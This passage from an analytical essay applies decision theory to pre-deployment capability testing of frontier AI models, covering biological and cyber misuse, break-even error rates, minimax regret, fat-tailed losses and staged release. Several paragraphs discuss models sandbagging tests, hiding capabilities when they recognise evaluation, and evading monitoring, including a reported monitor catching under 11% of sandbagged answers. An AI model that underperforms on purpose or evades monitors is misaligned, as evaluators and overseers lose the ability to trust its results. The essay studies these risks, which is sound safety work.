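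That supports a prior near 5% for a similar model today. But frontier models have improved a lot since, and both Anthropic and OpenAI treat their recent ones as able to help novices with known biological threats. This could easily put the prior above 41%, where the plausible error rates in the middle case begin to straddle the break-even point. It doesn't put the prior at 100%, because the companies' bar is lower than a ten-point gain in a laboratory.

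The 10% false-alarm rate also favors testing. At 50%, the high end of the range for written tests, there is no case in the table where testing pays at every miss rate in the range. If testing delayed the launch, at roughly $9 million a day in lost sales, a delay of about 15 days would be enough to make the miss range straddle the break-even point in the middle case.

Better elicitation would lower the miss rates but increase the number of straddling cells from four to six. If testers fine-tuned the model and ran enough trials, the miss range would be 5% to 30% instead of 20% to 47%. Testing would then be clearly worthwhile in two of the four cells that now straddle the break-even point. However, four of the cells where testing is now never worthwhile would become straddles, because a test that misses only 5% of dangerous models could be just worthwhile there.

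### Cyber misuse

The hacking calculation has no usable figure for *L* because *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives the extra harm only as a proportion of a baseline. The developer can still solve for the break-even harm and offer Sunstein's conditional justification.

The table keeps the biological assumptions about costs, safeguards and error rates. It shows the amount of extra harm per year for which testing is worthwhile at every miss rate from 20% to 47%.

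| Prior | Testing to decide on safeguards | Testing to decide on withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.7 billion to $7.1 billion | $24 billion to $115 billion |
| 50% | $1.1 billion to $2.4 billion | $16 billion to $39 billion |
| 90% | $0.92 billion to $0.97 billion | $14 billion to $16 billion |

Suppose the baseline harm were $100 billion a year, an invented figure. At a prior of 20%, a test to decide on safeguards would be worth running throughout the range of plausible error rates if the model raised that harm by between 1.7% and 7.1%. For a test to decide on withholding, the increase would have to be between 24% and 115%. A risk model that could estimate the increase to within a factor of two or three might therefore be enough to show whether a test is worth running, provided the baseline estimate was equally accurate.

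Changing the prior reverses the answer most easily here. If the harm were $30 billion a year, testing to decide whether to withhold the model would be worthwhile throughout the range at a prior of 20% or 50%. At 90%, the developer should withhold the model without testing.

A prior of 90% is plausible. OpenAI has concluded that GPT-6 Astra reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking, so a more capable successor would very probably reach it too. Testing the successor for the same capability would be worthwhile at every error rate in the range only if the harm were between $14 billion and $16 billion a year. If the harm were well below that, the developer should release the model with safeguards, and if it were well above, the developer should withhold the model. In both cases the test would barely help with this decision, even though nobody knows how large the harm would be. A test for some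 further capability, with a lower prior, might still be worth running.

Two of the borrowed assumptions fit hacking poorly. A model that finds security flaws also helps the people who repair them, so withholding it or blocking its use for security work hinders defenders as well as reducing sales. But a short delay might prevent more harm than it would in biology, if defenders got access first and used the time to fix flaws attackers would have exploited.

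The miss range also assumes that the model isn't sandbagging. If it were, testers who only prompted and observed it would miss 50% to 100% of dangerous models. At a prior of 20%, the break-even miss rate for a decision on withholding never exceeds 89%. OpenAI's reasoning monitor caught under 11% of Astra's covertly sandbagged answers. If testers caught dangerous models that rarely, they would miss more than 89% of them, and no estimate of the harm could justify relying on the test.

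## How to decide when the range straddles the break-even point

A developer can still make a decision if the plausible error rates lie on both sides of the break-even point. If it wants to minimize the expected loss from a single decision, only the average miss and false-alarm rates matter, not how widely the rates might vary.

In the running example, testing has an expected loss of $50 million × *m* plus $2.9 million, where *m* is the miss rate. Each additional percentage point of misses adds $0.5 million anywhere in the range, so the expected loss depends only on the average miss rate. If the miss rate could be anywhere from 10% to 50% and averages 30%, the expected loss is $17.9 million, the same as if the developer knew the rate was 30%. Testing beats the $19 million default even though the range extends well past the break-even point of 32.2%.

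*Strategies for Efficient Computation of the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information* states that an analyst can replace each input to a formula with its average and get the right answer if the formula is a sum of products and the inputs are independent of one another. The formula for the expected loss from testing is a sum of products.

In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), the economist Charles Manski criticizes medical researchers for treating an interval that straddles zero as if it settled the question. He discusses an early COVID-19 trial in China, in which 19 of 99 severely ill patients given a pair of antiviral drugs died within 28 days, compared with 25 of 100 given only standard care. The 95% interval for the difference in death rates ran from 17.3 percentage points lower with the drugs to 5.7 points higher, and the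 researchers concluded that the drugs had no benefit. Manski replies that the estimate favored the drugs, though not conclusively, and that no standard treatment for the new disease worked notably well at the time. Requiring the interval to exclude zero puts the whole burden of proof on the drugs. A developer puts the same burden on a pre-deployment test by refusing to use the test until every plausible miss rate is below the break-even point.

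The error rate is worth measuring when its range straddles the break-even point. Suppose the miss rate is either 10% or 50%, with equal probability. A developer that knew the true rate would test if it were 10% and apply the precaution if it were 50%, reducing its expected loss from $17.9 million to about $13.5 million.

A small study could provide most of that gain. Suppose the developer runs the test on five reference models known to be dangerous, and stops using the test if two or more pass. This would save $3.2 million on average, before the cost of the study, and the result would also help with later models. Manski makes a similar point about a melanoma trial that enrolled 1,939 patients to meet the usual standards of statistical power. He and Aleksey Tetenov calculated that 488 would have been enough to choose between the treatments with an expected loss no greater than the trial's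 planners had implicitly accepted.

### When the test misses the worst dangers

The averages can mislead if the miss rate varies with the stakes. Suppose half of dangers would cost $200 million if missed and half would cost $1,800 million, and the test misses the more harmful kind more often.

| Loss from a missed danger (*L*) | Miss rate | Expected loss from misses | Expected loss from testing |
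|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 10% | $1 million | $3.9 million |
| $1,800 million | 50% | $45 million | $47.9 million |
| Average: $1,000 million | 30% | $23 million | $25.9 million |

The average miss rate of 30% is below the break-even point, but testing does $6.9 million worse than the default. The developer should instead use the loss-weighted miss rate, which is the average of *m* × *L* divided by the average of *L*. Here it is 460/1,000, or 46%. The loss-weighted rate exceeds the ordinary average by the covariance of *m* and *L* divided by the average of *L*. If the prior also varies, the weights are *p* × *L*.

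The test could also be better at catching the more harmful models. If it missed 10% of them and 50% of the less harmful ones, the loss-weighted miss rate would be 14%, and testing would beat the default by $9.1 million.

Capability tests could plausibly miss the most dangerous models either more or less often than other dangerous models. A model that could do exceptional harm may also be better at recognizing a test and hiding what it can do. But a model far above the pass mark is less likely to fall below it by chance than one only slightly above. A study using reference models won't settle this if they are all weaker than the models developers worry about most, and a low miss rate on them could then be falsely reassuring.

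The false-alarm rate can also be weighted by loss, and the weighted rate may be higher than the ordinary one because the harmless models that score highest are often the most useful. Suppose a needless precaution would cost $10 million for half of harmless models and $30 million for the other half, and the test flags 5% of the first group and 15% of the second. The loss-weighted false-alarm rate is then 12.5%, compared with an ordinary rate of 10%. This lowers the break-even miss rate only to about 31%, so the developer should worry more about how *m* varies with *L*.

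### Averages, worst cases and regret

To calculate an average, somebody has to judge how likely each miss rate is. A developer that can't defend such a judgment can use a rule that needs only the range. The table compares the developer's options in the running example when the miss rate is between 10% and 50%.

| Action | Loss at 10% misses | Loss at 50% misses | Loss at the midpoint | Largest loss | Largest regret |
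|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and follow the result | $7.9 million | $27.9 million | $17.9 million | $27.9 million | $8.9 million |
| Apply the precaution untested | $19 million | $19 million | $19 million | $19 million | $11.1 million |

These are all expected losses, given the miss rate. Regret is an action's expected loss minus that of the best action at the same miss rate. Testing has the lower average loss and the lower maximum regret, but applying the precaution has the lower worst-case loss.

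In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, recommends minimizing the average loss when the probabilities are known (Robbins, 1951, *Book Reviews*). When they are not, the statistician can treat nature as an opponent trying to cause the largest possible loss, and choose the action that makes that loss as small as possible. Wald thought this attitude "perhaps not unreasonable". Economists call the rule maximin when they count benefits instead of losses.

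Robbins objected that nature is not trying to harm the statistician, and that most statisticians have at least vague feelings about which possibilities are more likely. One of his examples is estimating a proportion from a sample. With 10,000 observations, the worst-case rule is slightly more accurate than the sample proportion when the true proportion is between about 43% and 57%, and less accurate otherwise. At a true proportion of 5%, its average squared error is about five times that of the sample proportion.

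The worst-case rule has the same weakness here. Suppose the developer is 99% sure that the miss rate is 10% but sees a 1% chance that it is 50%. Testing then has an expected loss of only $8.1 million, yet a developer following the rule would still choose a precaution that loses $19 million. But Robbins's objection is weaker when there is a real opponent. Attackers look for whatever the testers failed to find, and a sandbagging model may be trying to pass. In those cases it makes sense to give the top of the range more weight than it would get from using the midpoint.

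Averaging is only as reliable as the probabilities it uses. Manski accepts it when those probabilities have a credible basis, but notes that its advocates have long struggled to say what makes them credible. He favors minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. The decision-maker works out each action's regret in every case that might be true and chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest. When there are two treatments, regret is the probability of choosing the wrong one multiplied by the loss from doing so, so the rule accounts for both kinds of error and how much each matters. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) also recommends minimax regret when probabilities are hard to assign, and repeats the criticism that maximin is unreasonably pessimistic.

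In the AI example, minimax regret amounts to comparing the midpoint of the range with the break-even point. Testing's largest regret occurs at the top of the range and the precaution's at the bottom, and each is $50 million times the distance to 32.2%. If the midpoint is below 32.2%, the top is closer to the break-even point than the bottom is, so the developer should test. The choice therefore depends heavily on the ends of the range, which are often its least reliable part. Raising the upper limit from 50% to 55% moves the midpoint to 32.5% and changes the choice from testing to the precaution.

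A developer with many similar models can reduce its largest regret further, to about $4.9 million per model, by testing 55.5% of them and applying the precaution to the rest. *Tuberculosis diagnosis and treatment under uncertainty* (Cassidy and Manski, 2019) makes a similar case for diversifying when doctors have only partial knowledge of a test's accuracy or of how common the disease is. The developer could also use the results from the tested models to decide whether to test more.

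Logic alone can't settle which rule is right. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) studies treatment choices where even unlimited data of the kind available would leave a range of possible effects. It proves that every decision rule in this setting is admissible, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in every possible case and better in some. A developer that can defend rough probabilities should use the average, because that uses everything it knows. Minimax regret is a good check, and if the two disagree, the developer should re-examine the probabilities and the ends of the range.

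### When a test adds only uncertainty

For a developer that guards against the worst case, the result of a poorly understood test can be worse than no result. Obradović and Ziegler (2026) study this effect, which statisticians call dilation, in *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test*. It occurs when the plausible error rates include both those of a useless test, for which *m* + *f* = 1, and those of an informative one. Whatever the result, the probability of disease then widens from a single figure to a range that includes that figure.

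Suppose an AI model may be sandbagging, so the test's miss rate could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, while the false-alarm rate is still 10%. The break-even miss rate is 90%, where the test flags the same share of dangerous models as of harmless ones. If the developer initially puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 5%, that chance is between 2.8% and 5.5% after a pass and between 0% and 21% after an alarm. Both ranges include the original 5%. Obradović and Ziegler prove that a doctor who knows a test has this property and guards against the worst case will decline it if it costs anything.

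The common cause, according to Obradović and Ziegler, is that researchers check a test against another imperfect test. One influential study recommended chest scans for detecting COVID-19 because the scans were positive in 96.5% of patients who had tested positive for the virus. Even if that virus test caught 90% of infections and never gave a false positive, they could not rule out that the scan result was unrelated to infection. AI testers who check one written test against another could easily have the same problem.

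Uncertainty about the prior has a different effect on decision-makers who dislike it. Sevim and Felder (2022), in *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion*, model doctors who dislike not knowing the probability of disease. This dislike makes testing more attractive if the default is no treatment and less attractive if the default is treatment, because testing reduces the spread of outcomes, but treatment reduces it more. If the AI developer's prior could be either 1% or 9%, its expected loss ranges from $10 million to $90 million if it releases the model untested, from $6 million to $29.8 million with a test that misses 30%, and from $18.2 million to $19.8 million with the precaution. A developer that dislikes this uncertainty would therefore lean toward the precaution, even though testing has the lowest expected loss on average.

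### Whether anyone can estimate the losses

All of these rules use figures for *L* and *D*. Kaivanto, whose cutoff model balances the same two errors, argues that nobody can credibly identify them for general-purpose AI. The possible uses are open-ended, and some users are careless or malicious. Developers would also have to anticipate harmful combinations of AI tools. Even where estimates exist, rival interest groups will dispute them.

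This is a strong objection to estimating a model's total harm and benefit, but developers usually don't need those totals to use a capability test. Kaivanto's own advice is to consider one specific intervention at a time, because its costs can then be determined. To decide whether to add a biology filter, a developer needs to estimate the biological harm the filter prevents and the legitimate work it blocks, but not the model's value to programmers.

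Withholding the whole model is harder, because *D* then includes every use anyone might have made of it. Withholding also prevents harms unrelated to the capability being tested, so an *L* based only on biology is too low. The objection therefore applies most strongly to the previous section's calculations for withholding, where the result was already most sensitive to the value lost by withholding.

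When the decision depends on a disputed figure, the developer can at least show which one. Kaivanto similarly sees the main value of his cutoff model as giving regulators a structure for reasoning rather than a formula to follow slavishly.

### Extreme losses

The worst possible outcomes may be so bad that they dominate the average. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that when nobody can put narrow limits on the damage from a catastrophe, uncertainty about how the world works gives the probability distribution a "fat tail", so extreme losses remain likely enough to outweigh other considerations. In the limiting case, the expected loss is infinite, a result economists call the dismal theorem.

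For a developer that takes the precaution by default, the break-even miss rate is inversely proportional to the average *L*. To see how the tail of *L*'s distribution affects this rate, suppose *L* is at least $500 million and the chance that it exceeds a larger amount *x* is ($500 million / *x*)ᵃ. A smaller exponent *a* means a fatter tail.

| Exponent (*a*) | Median *L* | Average *L* | Break-even miss rate |
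|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $707 million | $1,000 million | 32.2% |
| 1.5 | $794 million | $1,500 million | 21.5% |
| 1.1 | $939 million | $5,500 million | 5.9% |
| 1 | $1,000 million | infinite | 0% |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the median rises by less than half, but the tolerable miss rate falls from about a third to zero. Experts could therefore agree closely on how bad a typical catastrophe would be and still disagree about whether any real test is good enough.

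One reply is that there is only so much to lose, so losses can't be infinite. If the analyst uses an exponent of 1 but caps each loss at $100 trillion, the average *L* is $6.6 billion and the break-even miss rate is 4.9%. Raising the cap a hundredfold lowers the break-even miss rate only to 3.6%. The cap matters much more if the tail is fatter still.

Weitzman concluded that economists should admit that such an estimate might be "arbitrarily inaccurate", depending on the assumed damage, the fatness of the tail and where they cut it off. Devanney quotes this passage in *Where Marty Weitzman Went Wrong*, calls it a polite way of saying that the results are useless, and thinks that goes too far.

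An infinite loss would be a poor guide in any case. It would favor the precaution for every model with any chance of being dangerous, and it couldn't rank two safeguards that both left some risk, since the expected loss would be infinite with either. But the table does give a good reason not to rely on a passed test to remove a precaution against the worst harms. If the plausible tails imply a break-even miss rate of 5% or less, hardly any real tests have a range low enough to justify removing the precaution, so the developer should keep it on every model.

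### A precise threshold built on guesses

A break-even miss rate of 32.2% looks more exact than it is. In *Econometrics for Decision Making*, Manski (2019) warns against "as-if optimization", in which analysts estimate a model's inputs and then make the choice that would be best if those estimates were accurate. He recommends judging such a decision rule by how well it performs in every situation that might be true, including those the model leaves out.

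Suppose the developer's $1,000 million for *L* is a central guess, and the true figure is equally likely to be half or double that. The test misses 30% of dangerous models, so a developer that compares this rate with 32.2% will use the test.

| True *L* | Testing | Precaution | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $10.4 million | $19 million | $8.6 million |
| $2,000 million | $32.9 million | $19 million | −$13.9 million |
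| Average: $1,250 million | $21.7 million | $19 million | −$2.7 million |

Halving and doubling don't cancel out when averaged, so the average *L* rises to $1,250 million. The break-even miss rate is then 25.8%, and the test fails. As with the bioterrorism forecast, the formula requires the average rather than a central guess.

A developer who decides without a threshold, or chooses a neutral-looking pass mark, still relies on guesses. Writing the guesses down lets other people find errors in them. The developer should publish the inputs with the threshold and round the threshold, to "about a third" in the running example, so that nobody treats a miss rate of 31% as safely below it.

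### Adding a staged release

Besides releasing a model or applying a single precaution, developers can also run further tests, limit who gets access at first, or watch how people use the model and adjust their plans. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the variety of possible release strategies and the uncertainty about their effects among the reasons release decisions are hard.

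Suppose that in the running example, when a model passes its test, the developer first releases it to a limited group of users and monitors what they do. If the model is dangerous, 10% of the harm happens during this stage. Monitoring reveals the danger in 60% of cases, and the developer then applies the precaution in time to prevent the other 90%. If the model is harmless, monitoring never flags it, but the stage costs $4 million, mostly in delayed benefits. These figures are invented, like the others in the example.

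A missed danger now costs $460 million on average instead of $1,000 million, because the developer loses $100 million during the stage and has a 40% chance of losing the other $900 million. The expected loss from testing followed by a staged release is $23 million × *m* plus $6.3 million.

| Plan | Loss at 10% misses | Loss at 50% misses | Loss at the midpoint | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
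| Test, then full release after a pass | $7.9 million | $27.9 million | $17.9 million | $10.1 million |
| Test, then staged release after a pass | $8.6 million | $17.8 million | $13.2 million | $0.7 million |
| Apply the precaution untested | $19 million | $19 million | $19 million | $11.1 million |

Adding a staged release after testing raises the break-even miss rate from 32.2% to 55.1%, so the whole range of 10% to 50% now falls below it. Testing followed by a staged release is the best option on average, in the worst case and by minimax regret. The stage costs slightly more than it saves if the miss rate is near 10%, but it saves $10.1 million if the rate is 50%. The test is still needed, because a staged release of every model without testing has an expected loss of $26.8 million, which is worse than the precaution.

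Most of the gain comes from the developer's ability to act on what monitoring finds, which is worth $8.1 million at a miss rate of 30%. Economists call this option value, and Kaivanto argues that a full account of the losses should include it. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this value because it can't take them back.

The developer needs to know how well its monitoring works. With a 50% miss rate, a staged release beats the precaution only if monitoring catches at least 55% of the dangerous models that passed the test. Those models may be the hardest to catch, especially if the same skill at hiding lets them evade both the test and the monitoring. Attackers could also wait for the full release. Monitoring is more promising for hacking, where misuse is frequent and leaves traces, than for biology, where the first clear sign of misuse might be an epidemic.

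A staged release can also reduce the harm even if it reveals nothing new about the model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a laboratory that can release a hacking-capable model to everyone, withhold it, or give it to defenders first. Defenders need time to find a flaw, write and test a patch, and get users to install it, while attackers need only a working exploit. Giving both sides a better model at once therefore speeds up attacks without helping defenders much. A head start lets defenders patch flaws while attackers are still using the previous generation of models.

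Landolt and colleagues applied this to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners before any public release. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. In the main version of the game, the best head start was 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 with an immediate public release. When the researchers varied the models' assumed abilities, giving defenders early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on which pair of successive models they compared.

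These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The estimates of what each model can do came from a panel of AI-simulated experts, and the game covers at most three vulnerabilities at a time. Landolt and colleagues set the cost of delay within the range where a limited head start can be the best choice. Their game also has only one laboratory, so no rival can cut the head start short by releasing a similar model. American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a developer might not get a 24-week head start.
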